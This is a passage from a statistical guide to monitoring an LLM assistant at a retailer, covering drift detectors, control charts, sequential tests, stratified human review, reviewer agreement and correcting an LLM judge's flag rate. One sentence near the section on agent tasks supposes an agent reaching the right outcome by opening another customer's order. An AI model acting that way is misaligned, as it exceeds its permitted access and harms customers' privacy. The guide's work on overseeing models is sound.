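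Some figures are more worth watching than others. In 5,293 requests that users had rated, Levit and colleagues found that seven of the dimensions, including sentiment, type of request and word count, consistently helped to predict the rating, though each improved the prediction only slightly. Some individual values were more informative. For example, users gave a thumbs-down to 93% of the requests that expressed frustration. The paper gives conflicting figures for the overall share of thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how unusual 93% is.

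### Comparing this week with a baseline

The refusal rate is one percentage a day, which is easy to plot. Topics and lengths each have a distribution, so the retailer needs a way to express the difference between two distributions as one number.

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether today's applicants resemble the ones their model was built on. For each category, q is the share in the baseline and P is the share now:

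PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P/q)

Suppose questions about late parcels normally make up 5,000 of a retailer's 50,000 weekly questions, and a strike triples them to 15,000 while the number of other questions stays the same. Their share rises from 10% to 25%, and the share of all other questions falls from 90% to 75%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.15 × ln(2.5) − 0.15 × ln(0.833), or 0.16. Under a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) review this rule in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. *Metric Hub* (2026) sets the upper limit at 0.2, so a PSI of 0.22 is small under the first rule but significant under the second.

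Neither rule accounts for sample size. On large samples, a fixed limit can miss changes that are real and important. If questions about recalled products doubled from 0.5% to 1% of traffic (from 250 to 500 a week), the PSI would be only about 0.0035. The PSI also becomes infinite when a category is present in one period and absent in the other, as happens with any new topic. Levit and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, a related measure that always lies between 0 and 1.

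The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test suits quantities with a natural order, such as message length. For every length x, it takes the share of messages no longer than x in each period, and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

If 40% of June's messages and 34% of July's had 20 words or fewer, and the gap is smaller at every other length, then D is 0.06. With 400 messages from each month, D would have to exceed about 0.096 to be significant at the 5% level, so this difference could be due to chance. With 50,000 messages from each month, any D above about 0.009 is significant.

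With that much data, the test will reject "no change" nearly every week, because customers' messages are never distributed in exactly the same way twice. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 bank customers in each period. A change from 50% men to 50.5% gives a p-value of 0.15%, though few people would call the population unstable. They recommend an effect size that doesn't depend on the sample size, |P − q| / √(q(1 − q)), where q is the original proportion and P is the new one. In this example it is 0.01, far below the 0.3 they treat as the usual threshold for practical importance.

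That mark would be a bad choice for the retailer's flag rate. The rise from 8% to 8.75% has an effect size of only 0.03, yet it could mean 500 more wrong answers a week. The retailer should set its own limit for each figure, based on how a change of that size would affect customers.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which the previous section used to compare model outputs, also works on customers' messages. A model first turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. MMD then calculates the distance between two periods from the average similarity of messages within and between them. It needs no list of topics, so it can detect a subject that nobody thought to define, but the distance doesn't show what the subject is. Like KS, MMD flags trivial differences when samples are large. It is also slow, since comparing two days of 7,143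 messages each takes about 102 million similarity scores. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that an approximation that needs much less computation reached the same decision as exact MMD, though in only three test scenarios.

### How the detectors perform

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift, using census records with 14 features rather than language-model traffic. PSI, with ten bins and a limit of 0.2, gave a false alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, on 12 days with 150 records, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more. This is roughly as expected, because with a large baseline, chance alone produces a PSI of about (number of bins − 1)/(batch size). For a batch of 50, that is 0.18, just under the limit, and any of the 14 features could set off the alarm.

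Singh also shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years. KS detected the largest shift on up to 90% of days, while MMD with its default settings detected almost nothing, so its low false alarm rate is of little value. Singh concludes that stricter limits cut false alarms considerably, but the detailed tables list identical counts with and without them, perhaps because the software had already applied a correction.

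Seegmiller and Preum compared real users' prompts to language models and included 72 random splits of the same conversations as a null test, which makes their study a useful test of the drift measures themselves. Their main measure, MAUVE, also works on embeddings, and lower scores mean larger shifts. It scored 0.96 for the random splits and 0.05 for prompts from different regions, a far larger shift than those over time or between user groups. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds the new prompts, barely distinguished the real shifts from the random splits. A retailer using perplexity might have concluded that its traffic was stable.

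The regional shift also coincided with a large drop in quality. Models trained on another region's prompts lost 88% of comparisons and won 1%. In the comparisons over time, both the shift and the losses grew as the gap between training and testing lengthened. So a shift measure can be somewhat useful for judging harm within one kind of change, even though it ranked changes over time and changes of user group in the wrong order.

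Levit and colleagues used their measure to compare live traffic with the test set that staff had assembled by hand for the Excel assistant. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than a random shuffle, the test set scored 0.284. A synthetic set built to match a week of traffic scored 0.917. An LLM judge rated the assistant's accuracy at 4.29 out of 5 on the old set and 3.71 on the matched one, so the old tests had apparently been too easy. The retailer can run the same comparison on its fixed prompt set and add questions on any live topics that are missing.

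Detectors can also help identify people who try to copy a rented model by collecting its answers. Each query looks ordinary on its own, so the detectors in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compare a whole window of queries with normal traffic.

None of these measures shows whether the answers have become worse. To check that, Dolin and colleagues use a separate test of whether performance has dropped by more than a limit set in advance. This test needs graded answers.

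### The daily control chart

A control chart plots one figure over time, with limits that mark how far it should vary by chance. Factories have used control charts for about a century. The limits usually lie three standard errors, or three sigma, above and below the baseline.

The retailer's assistant gives about 7,143 answers a day. With a flag rate of 8%, the standard error for one day is √(0.08 × 0.92/7,143), or 0.32 percentage points, so limits set three standard errors from the mean are about 7.0% and 9.0%. If nothing changes, 0.27% of days fall outside them, which is an average of one false alarm every 370 days.

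If the error rate rises from 4% to 5%, the flag rate becomes 0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 8.75%, which is still inside the limits. Chance will push the daily figure over 9.0% on about one day in four, so the retailer waits about four days on average for a signal. The weekly total shows the change much more clearly, because with 50,000 answers the standard error is only 0.12 points and 8.75% lies about six standard errors above the baseline. A daily chart gives early warning of large changes, but a weekly one is better for moderate changes like this.

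These limits assume that the answers are independent. If each conversation contributes four answers that resemble one another as much as in the earlier example, the true standard error is about 1.4 times as large. The limits should then be 6.7% and 9.3%, and the same rise triggers the daily chart only about one day in ten. The retailer can estimate sigma from the variation between ordinary days rather than guess it. It should also adjust the limits for volume, because on a quiet day with 3,000 answers they widen to about 6.5% and 9.5% even if the answers are independent.

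### Adding up small deviations

A control chart treats each day separately, so five slightly high days in a row count for nothing. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds them up. Each day, the retailer converts the flag rate into z, the number of standard errors above the baseline, subtracts a small allowance (usually 0.5), and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + z − 0.5)

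The chart signals when S passes a threshold, often 5. Here is a week in which no day comes near the 9.0% limit:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 8.4% | 8.2% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| z | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| S | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 |

The CUSUM chart signals on day 7. Its advantage over the daily chart is greatest for small, lasting changes. If the flag rate rises to 8.3%, which could mean 200 more wrong answers a week, the daily chart takes about 47 days on average to signal and CUSUM takes about 12. CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 930 days if the retailer tracks only rises, or about once in 465 days if it runs a second sum for falls.

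*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes the standard way to judge a chart by its average run length, which is the average number of points before a signal. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. Raising the threshold lengthens it in both cases. *KAISEN* (2026) demonstrates this trade-off in 48 simulated runs on medical risk models. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but detections fell from 41 to 38 and the typical delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods. For most teams, the reduction in false alarms would probably be worth the missed and delayed detections.

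CUSUM can track any daily number. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that ran it on the MMD between old and new audio recordings. The retailer could do the same with customers' messages.

### Tests that allow repeated looking

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm each time someone runs it when nothing has changed, so someone who runs it every morning will eventually get one.

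Sequential tests avoid this. One kind, the e-process, works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The retailer starts with a stake of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the stake by 0.0875/0.08 if the validator flagged the answer and by 0.9125/0.92 if it didn't. When the flag rate really is 8%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 1 in 20 chance that the stake ever reaches 20, however often anyone looks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that this limit holds whatever the reason for stopping.

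If the flag rate is 8.75% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 8,000 answers on average, or just over a day. But if the assistant runs normally for months first, the stake shrinks almost to nothing and takes a long time to recover. Practical versions adjust the size of the bets or restart at intervals, and the restarts need their own allowance for false alarms. The guarantee fails if flagged answers come in clusters, or if the normal rate is higher on some days than on others.

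In *Who Drifted* (2026), Li compared the options on streams of 1,200 items from public collections of chatbot answers and summaries. Each method tracked the gap between an LLM judge's scores and fixed human scores to detect a switch from one version of the judge to another. An ordinary test, repeated after each new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of those of summaries. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, gave few false alarms after being tuned on separate unchanged streams, but it detected the switch in only 8% of runs for chatbot answers and 40% for summaries. An e-process detected it in 97% and 83%, with false alarms in about 3%.

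Li designed the e-process, and it needed many human-scored items. With only 50 items and less frequent checks, it detected the switch in just 7% of runs. Neither limitation changes the finding that the repeated ordinary test failed. The experiment is also a reminder that updating an LLM judge can change the flag rate while the assistant stays the same.

### The cost of many charts

A three-sigma chart gives a false alarm about once a year. With 20 independent metrics, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.9973²⁰, or 5.3%, which works out to about one every 19 days. If the retailer also splits each metric by five topics, it has 100 charts and a false alarm about every four days. Staff who investigate several of these and find nothing will start to ignore the charts.

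The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of charts. To get back to one false alarm a year across all 20 charts, the retailer would need to widen the limits to about 3.8 sigma. The rise to 8.75% would then trigger the daily flag-rate chart about one day in 13 instead of one in four. Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. These methods usually lose less sensitivity.

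Real metrics aren't independent, so a single outage in the order system can set off three alarms by raising tool errors, retries and escalations on the same afternoon. The retailer can also keep tight limits on only the four or five figures that would prompt action and plot the rest for reference.

### Weekly cycles and moving baselines

Suppose the validator normally flags 9.2% of answers on Mondays, when customers ask about deliveries that went wrong over the weekend, and 7.5% on Saturdays. A chart centred on 8% would signal drift on most Mondays even if nothing had changed. The retailer can compare each Monday with earlier Mondays, but collecting a dozen takes three months. A seven-day total is quicker because it always contains one of each weekday. Longer cycles require older data for comparison. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that old distributions often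 return with the seasons, so this December may resemble last December more than it resembles November.

Many teams use a moving baseline, such as the average of the previous 28 days. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found that fixed baselines raise alarms at natural change, while moving baselines adjust to harmful change if it is slow enough. Suppose the flag rate starts at 8% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a day. After 200 days it has reached 10%, but each day it is only about 0.15 points above the average of the previous 28 days, which is less than half a standard error. A chart with a moving baseline would signal about once in six months, compared with once a year if the rate were stable. A chart with a baseline fixed at 8% would by then signal almost every day.

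As with the weekly prompt runs, the retailer should compare against both baselines. It should reset the fixed baseline only after someone has graded a sample of recent answers. Otherwise, worse answers could become the standard for later comparisons.

### Breaking the figures down by group

The rise to 8.3% that took the daily chart 47 days to detect might come entirely from one group. Suppose 5% of answers go to customers in a region with its own returns rules, and an edit to the help pages triples the error rate there from 4% to 12%. The validator would then flag 14% of that region's answers. At 357 answers a day, a separate chart for the region would have an upper limit of about 12.3% and would signal on about four days in five.

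Li found the same effect when lowering answer quality in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics did not detect the mild version of this drop at any of the three sampling rates tested, while separate monitors for each topic did.

For very small groups, the retailer should use weekly totals or CUSUM instead of a daily chart. In a group with 20 answers a day, the daily chart's upper limit is about 26%, so only a very large increase would trigger an alarm. The retailer should also choose the groups before it looks at the results, since someone who searches a hundred groups after an alarm will usually find one that looks bad by chance.

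## Reviewing a sample of outputs by hand

Someone has to read the answers to find out whether a higher flag rate means more mistakes. Reading all 50,000 would take 2,500 hours a week at three minutes per answer, while reading a sample of 400 takes 20 hours.

### The procedure

1. List every answer that counts under the measurement plan. An answer missing from the list can't enter the sample, so a logging fault leaves a gap in the result.
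2. Have a computer draw from the list at random, and record the chance that each answer had of being drawn. Reviewers may not swap a tedious answer for an easier one.
3. Hide the validator's verdict, and shuffle flagged and passed answers together.
4. Grade each answer by a written rubric, with the customer's order record and the policy in force at the time to hand.
5. Give some of the answers to two reviewers, who grade them separately.
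6. Have a third person settle the disagreements, but keep the original grades.
7. Weight each grade by the number of answers it stands for, and report the rate with a confidence interval and the number of answers nobody could judge.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps for a model that advises clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinicians used it in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024. The researchers drew 1,500 at random from the consultations in which the clinician had asked for the fullest form of advice, keeping each age group's share the same as in the whole. They picked 30 physicians from 162 applicants, trained them for half a day, and had them practise on 30 records that four other physicians had already graded.

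The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 of the 1,469 records left for the main review, or 7.8% (95% interval 6.5% to 9.3%). They rated 37 of these, or 2.5% of the 1,469, as major concerns. These rates apply only to consultations in which a clinician chose to ask, and clinicians may have asked more often about difficult cases.

### Estimating a rate and hunting for failures

Some review is meant to find failures, not to estimate how often they occur. Staff may search the log for the word "recall" or read the angriest conversations, and the better they are at finding failures, the less their finds resemble ordinary traffic. The answers the validator flags are worth reading because 40% of them are wrong, so an hour spent on them turns up ten times as many mistakes as an hour of random reading. But they include none of the wrong answers that passed the validator, so reading more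 of them can't show whether there are 400 of those or 2,300.

Complaints have a different problem because nobody knows how likely a wrong answer is to draw one. Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that when investigators choose which items people grade, they know each item's chance of selection and can correct for it. Customers, however, decide for themselves whether to give feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of a coding assistant rated about 0.6% of its replies. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed systems, with some topics drawing 10 to 30 times as much feedback as others.

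Suppose 10% of the retailer's customers press a feedback button after a wrong answer and 1% do so after a correct one. The retailer would then get 200 ratings of wrong answers and 480 of correct ones. Even if every customer judged perfectly, 29% of the rated answers would be wrong, compared with 4% of all answers. Collecting more ratings would only make the 29% more precise. Reweighting by topic would correct only for differences between topics. The retailer would need a random sample anyway to learn how much more often unhappy customers respond.

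Customers also misjudge answers. Someone wrongly told that he has 60 days to return a coat may well press thumbs-up. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of a production chatbot often skipped the button after a clarifying question and typically pressed it at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. One person can also distort a small total. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), 41 of 283 downvotes came from a single upload because one user downvoted heavily.

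Other complaints concern one person's taste. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found an error. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort negative feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone asking the same question.

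Feedback is more useful as a clue to what went wrong. In the same study, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of real cases when it saw the user's feedback and 70% when it didn't. Those figures are rough, because another model judged whether the problem was fixed, and it agreed poorly with people on the real conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of feedback to improve models helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The retailer should read its complaints to learn what went wrong but leave them out of the error rate.

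### What a sample of 400 can show

Suppose reviewers find 16 wrong answers in a random 400. The simple formula used so far gives an interval of 2.1% to 5.9%, but it works badly when errors are few. With one error in 400, it would run from −0.2% to 0.7%. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of its statistics handbook, describes the Wilson interval, which can't go below zero:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

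Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of answers reviewed and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 16 errors in 400 answers, the interval is 2.5% to 6.4%, or about 1,240 to 3,200 wrong answers a week. It extends further above 4% than below it because the error count varies more from sample to sample when the true rate is higher. For very small counts, NIST also gives an exact method.

If the reviewers find no errors, the true rate may still be above zero. When the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers find no errors in 400 answers, the true rate could still be about 0.75%, or 375 wrong answers a week at a volume of 50,000.

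A rare failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers happens about five times a week at the retailer. By the same calculation, the retailer must review about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. At 400 answers a week, that takes 75 weeks.

Measuring a rare failure requires reviewing even more answers. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue for judging the margin of error relative to the rate being estimated. A margin of 1.9 points is tolerable for a rate of 4%, since it is about half the rate, but useless for severe errors that make up 0.04% of answers. Estimating that lower rate to within half its value requires reviewing about 38,000 randomly sampled answers.

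Comparing two periods is also expensive. For an 80% chance of telling 4% from 5%, using a test at the 5% level, each period needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.01² ≈ 6,700 reviews.

At 400 reviews a week, that is about four months of reviewing before the change and four months after it. Detecting a rise from 4% to 8% takes only about 550 reviews in each period. The retailer's weekly sample can therefore reveal a serious deterioration fairly quickly, but a drop from 4.3% to 3.8% in one week would be almost no evidence that the model had improved.

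### Reviewing flagged and passed answers separately

The retailer can use the validator's flags to choose a better sample. In stratified sampling, it divides the week's answers into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose it reviews 200 of the 4,000 flagged answers and finds 80 wrong, then reviews 200 of the 46,000 that passed and finds 2 wrong.

Each flagged answer in the sample represents 20 flagged answers from the week, and each passed answer represents 230 passed answers. Reviewers found 80 wrong answers in the flagged sample and 2 in the passed sample, so the estimate is 80 × 20 + 2 × 230, or 2,060 wrong answers, which is 4.1% of the week's total. Weighting each stratum's error rate by its share of traffic gives the same result (8% × 40% + 92% × 1%).

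Without the weights, the retailer would report 82 errors in 400, or 20.5%, which is five times too high. The unweighted figure would also change whenever the sampling plan changed. If the sample had 100 flagged answers and 300 passed ones, the figure would fall to about 11%, even though the assistant hadn't changed.

The variance of the weighted estimate is the sum of W² × p(1 − p)/n over the strata, where W is a stratum's share of all answers. With the retailer's true rates of 40% and 0.87%, the margin is

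1.96 × √(0.08² × 0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.92² × 0.0087 × 0.9913/200) ≈ 1.3 points.

A simple random sample of 400 outputs has a margin of error of 1.9 points and would have to grow to about 870 to match this. Telling a rate of 4% from one of 5% now takes about 3,100 reviews in each period instead of 6,700, provided the validator performs equally well in both periods.

Neyman allocation gives a more precise estimate than an equal split, though it is less convenient. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes this classical rule, which gives each stratum a number of reviews proportional to its size times its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). For the retailer, that means reviewing about 126 flagged answers and 274 passed ones.

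The rule depends on error rates that the retailer doesn't know in advance, and these can change. In the earlier example of a new returns policy, the validator's catch rate fell, and 2,300 wrong answers passed instead of 400. The table gives the margin of error for an ordinary week and for that one:

| How the retailer splits 400 reviews | Ordinary week | After the policy change |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all answers | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
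| In proportion: 32 flagged, 368 passed | 1.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Equally: 200 flagged, 200 passed | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Neyman, using ordinary rates: 126 flagged, 274 passed | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |

In the second week, the equal split does worse than no stratification because too few reviews go to the answers that passed. The weighted estimate would still be right on average, at 8%.

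Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same weakness in real evaluation data. They replayed different sampling plans on three sets of human preferences and on the answers of 19 question-answering systems, all of which already had human grades. Uneven allocation sometimes gave large gains, but it increased the error when the automatic scores were confident and the human grades disagreed with each other. They recommend starting with proportional sampling, which seems right for a retailer with a new validator. Once the retailer has a few months of grades, it can move towards the Neyman split.

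Reviewers can also use a pilot to set the allocation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes grading ten outputs from each stratum and then placing the remaining reviews where results vary most. That would not help the retailer much, because ten passed answers would include no errors about 92% of the time. Last month's grades are a better guide. Liu and colleagues also found that when they used a pilot to set the allocation and then pooled all the grades, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

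Even a sample of 200 passed answers will contain no errors about one time in six. The variance formula then treats the error rate in that stratum as exactly zero, so the estimated overall error rate is 3.2% with a margin of only 0.5 points, which excludes the true 4%. The retailer should instead apply the rule of three, which shows that up to 1.5% of the passed answers, or 690 a week, could be wrong. When the samples from both strata contain errors, it can use the method in *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, which puts an adjusted sample size into the Wilson calculation. With an adjusted size of 870 and an estimate of 4%, the interval is 2.9% to 5.5%.

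The same weighting lets the retailer search for problems in a particular group of answers and still estimate the overall rate. If 100 answers a week mention recalled products, reviewers can read all of them as a third stratum. Each of those answers then represents only itself, so reading them all doesn't distort the overall rate.

### How well reviewers agree

All these intervals assume that the grades are right. They allow for the luck of the draw and nothing else.

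In the Kenyan study, one evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 major safety concerns. Without those ten, the rate would be 1.8% instead of 2.5%, a difference about as large as the interval's margin for chance. That evaluator may have been too strict or more careful than the others. When Agweyu and colleagues later audited the major cases, many turned out to be judgement calls.

Different readings of a rubric can produce much larger gaps. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five people graded the same 30 outputs on whether an AI agent had kept to the scope of its task. One marked a single output below target and another marked 13. If the first graded the retailer's answers in June and the second in July, the scores would fall sharply even if the assistant had not changed. The retailer should therefore assign answers to reviewers at random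 every week and have new reviewers regrade some old answers.

Raw agreement is a poor measure when most answers are correct. Suppose two reviewers grade the same 400 answers and each marks 16 wrong, but only 10 of these are the same answers. They agree on 388 of the 400, or 97%. Two people who each marked 16 answers at random would agree on about 92%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

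κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.970 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or 0.61. If the two reviewers had agreed on only 4 wrong answers, raw agreement would still be 94%, but kappa would be 0.22. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites a convention in which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

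Kappa can also mislead when errors are rare, because a few disagreements can change it a lot. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts who checked a model's annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, yet kappa was 0.067 because nearly all the annotations were correct. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports another coefficient, Gwet's AC2, for this reason. AC2 never fell below 0.93 there, even for a quality on which the two graders gave identical scores only 64.3% of the time, so a high AC2 can also be too reassuring. The retailer would do better to publish how many answers each reviewer marked wrong and how many both marked wrong. It should also double-grade plenty of flagged answers, since a random sample of 100 would contain only about four errors.

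Agreement between reviewers depends on what they are asked to judge. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers gave yes-or-no verdicts on 200 specific criteria for exam answers and agreed on 94.5%, with a kappa of 0.82. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two people graded the harm in 60 model replies on a three-point scale and agreed on 70%, with a kappa of 0.54. Harm is also harder to judge than an exam answer, so the different scales don't fully explain the gap. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts graded emotional support from models, with a kappa of 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. With 60 items, the interval for endorsing ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so a small double-graded set measures agreement only roughly.

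Even so, the retailer should probably ask "Does the answer state the correct return period?" before asking for a score out of five. A total score can also hide the most important differences. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, blinded clinicians graded 292 pairs of hospital summaries. Total scores for the physicians' and the model's summaries didn't differ significantly, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's.

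A third grader can settle disagreements between the first two, but one who sees only disputed cases will never find the mistakes that both made. In *Beyond Belief*, the third grader's sheet mixed ten contested replies with ten on which the first two graders had agreed, without marking which were which. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, pairs of physicians searched the medical literature and then reached a consensus with a senior colleague. The retailer's reviewers can similarly look up the policy before they discuss a disagreement.

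### What reviewers miss

Two reviewers who agree can both be wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly marks 2% of correct ones. A true error rate of 4% then appears as 0.80 × 4% + 0.02 × 96%, or 5.1%. Reading more answers doesn't remove this error. In the stratified sample, reviewers' mistakes on passed answers matter most because each of those grades represents 230 answers. The retailer should have someone recheck all the passed answers that reviewers mark wrong, to remove false alarms, and a random batch of those they mark correct, to find errors they missed.

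People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Majority votes of up to seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies errors that most people make.

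In a later field experiment, 290 people labelled images on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous. They also labelled feedback images with known answers, and were told after each one whether they were right. When 20% of the feedback images were also cancerous, people missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half were, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, combined yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells, while combined and recalibrated probabilities missed about 9%.

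Checking an answer against a returns policy is slower and more explicit than recognising a cell, so the retailer's reviewers may miss far fewer errors. But only 4% of its answers are wrong, and a reviewer who has passed 30 in a row may start to skim. Mixing in already graded answers, half of them wrong, would counteract skimming and measure its effect. The equally split sample also helps, because about 20% of its answers are wrong.

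Outputs with known answers and repeated outputs can also reveal reviewer fatigue. The drug discovery study repeated five questions to see whether its graders were consistent. If the retailer's reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors in their first hour and 70% in their fourth, it should shorten the sessions. It should also shuffle the queue so the refund questions don't all come last.

Reviewers who can see the validator's verdict may defer to it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on how people follow wrong advice from a machine and overlook problems it didn't flag. Deciding before seeing the machine's advice reduces over-reliance, while explanations from the machine can increase it. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that people label less accurately when a model suggests wrong labels. Deference would be especially damaging for the retailer, which most needs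 to find the errors that the validator passed.

Hiding the verdict doesn't always work. The experts in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* could still identify the answers that drew on retrieved guidelines, so the study based its conclusions on measures that didn't depend on the raters. The retailer can test its own blinding by asking reviewers, after they finish grading, to guess which answers the validator flagged. Their guesses will be somewhat better than chance even if the blinding works, because flagged answers are wrong more often.

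Reviewers sometimes don't know the right answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues let annotators mark items as unfamiliar, and in one check they marked 16 of 110. If the retailer's reviewers find 16 wrong answers in a sample of 400 and can't judge another 20, the sample's error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 9%. The retailer should send those 20 to someone who knows the subject, though participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said qualified experts are hard to hire.

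The same participants worried about the cost of monitoring long agent tasks. If checking one task takes half an hour, reviewers can check 40 tasks in 20 hours, instead of 400 answers. Two failures in 40 give a rate of 5%, with a Wilson interval of 1.4% to 16.5%. Software can check the outcome of every task, so people need to read only a random sample of the logs. They still need to read that sample because an agent can reach the right outcome improperly, for instance by opening another customer's order.

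### What acceptance sampling offers

Factories used acceptance sampling to handle a similar problem long before language models existed. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch, called a lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the number of defects in the sample. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military used the method on bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

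The retailer could use such a plan before releasing a new prompt. It would have the assistant answer 400 questions drawn at random from last month's log, and accept the prompt if reviewers found no more than 23 wrong answers. A prompt with a true error rate of 4% would pass about 97% of the time, one with 6% about half the time, and one with 8% about 5% of the time. Writing the limit down beforehand makes it harder to excuse extra errors to meet a launch date.

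The sampling plan is for deciding whether to accept a lot, and NIST stresses that estimating the lot's quality isn't its main purpose, so a result of "accepted" doesn't replace an error rate with an interval. Under ASTM's sampling standard, a buyer who uses such a plan must also be willing to accept some defective items. That may be reasonable when the defect is a link to the wrong help page. For advice about a recalled heater, the retailer needs a separate rule that a single dangerous answer stops the release, along with extra test questions about recalled products.

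The analogy no longer applies once the assistant is live. A factory can keep a lot in the warehouse until the inspector has finished, but customers have already read last week's answers by the time reviewers check them. Rejecting that week's answers could only mean correcting the wrong ones reviewers found, looking for others like them and changing the system for the next week.

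## Combining automated judgements with human labels

At the end of a week, the retailer's validator, here an LLM judge, has checked all 50,000 answers, and reviewers have labelled a random 400 of them. The judge is biased, flagging 8% of answers when only 4% are wrong. The human labels are close to the truth, but with only 400 of them, the estimated error rate has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. The retailer could combine the two sets of judgements in several ways, some of which would give a worse estimate than the labels alone.

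### Working back from the flag rate

The flag rate mixes caught errors with false alarms. Collecting the terms that contain the error rate gives

flag rate = false alarm rate + (catch rate − false alarm rate) × error rate,

and solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

For the retailer, this is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.03/0.75, or 4%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if the catch rate is higher than the false alarm rate. If the two are equal, a flag gives no information about whether an answer is wrong, and the formula divides by zero.

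Because 96% of the answers are correct, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the retailer believed the false alarm rate was 6% instead of 5%, it would calculate an error rate of 2.7% instead of 4%. If it believed the catch rate was 70% instead of 80%, a mistake ten times as large, the estimate would rise only to 4.6%. With a false alarm rate of 9%, the formula would give a negative error rate.

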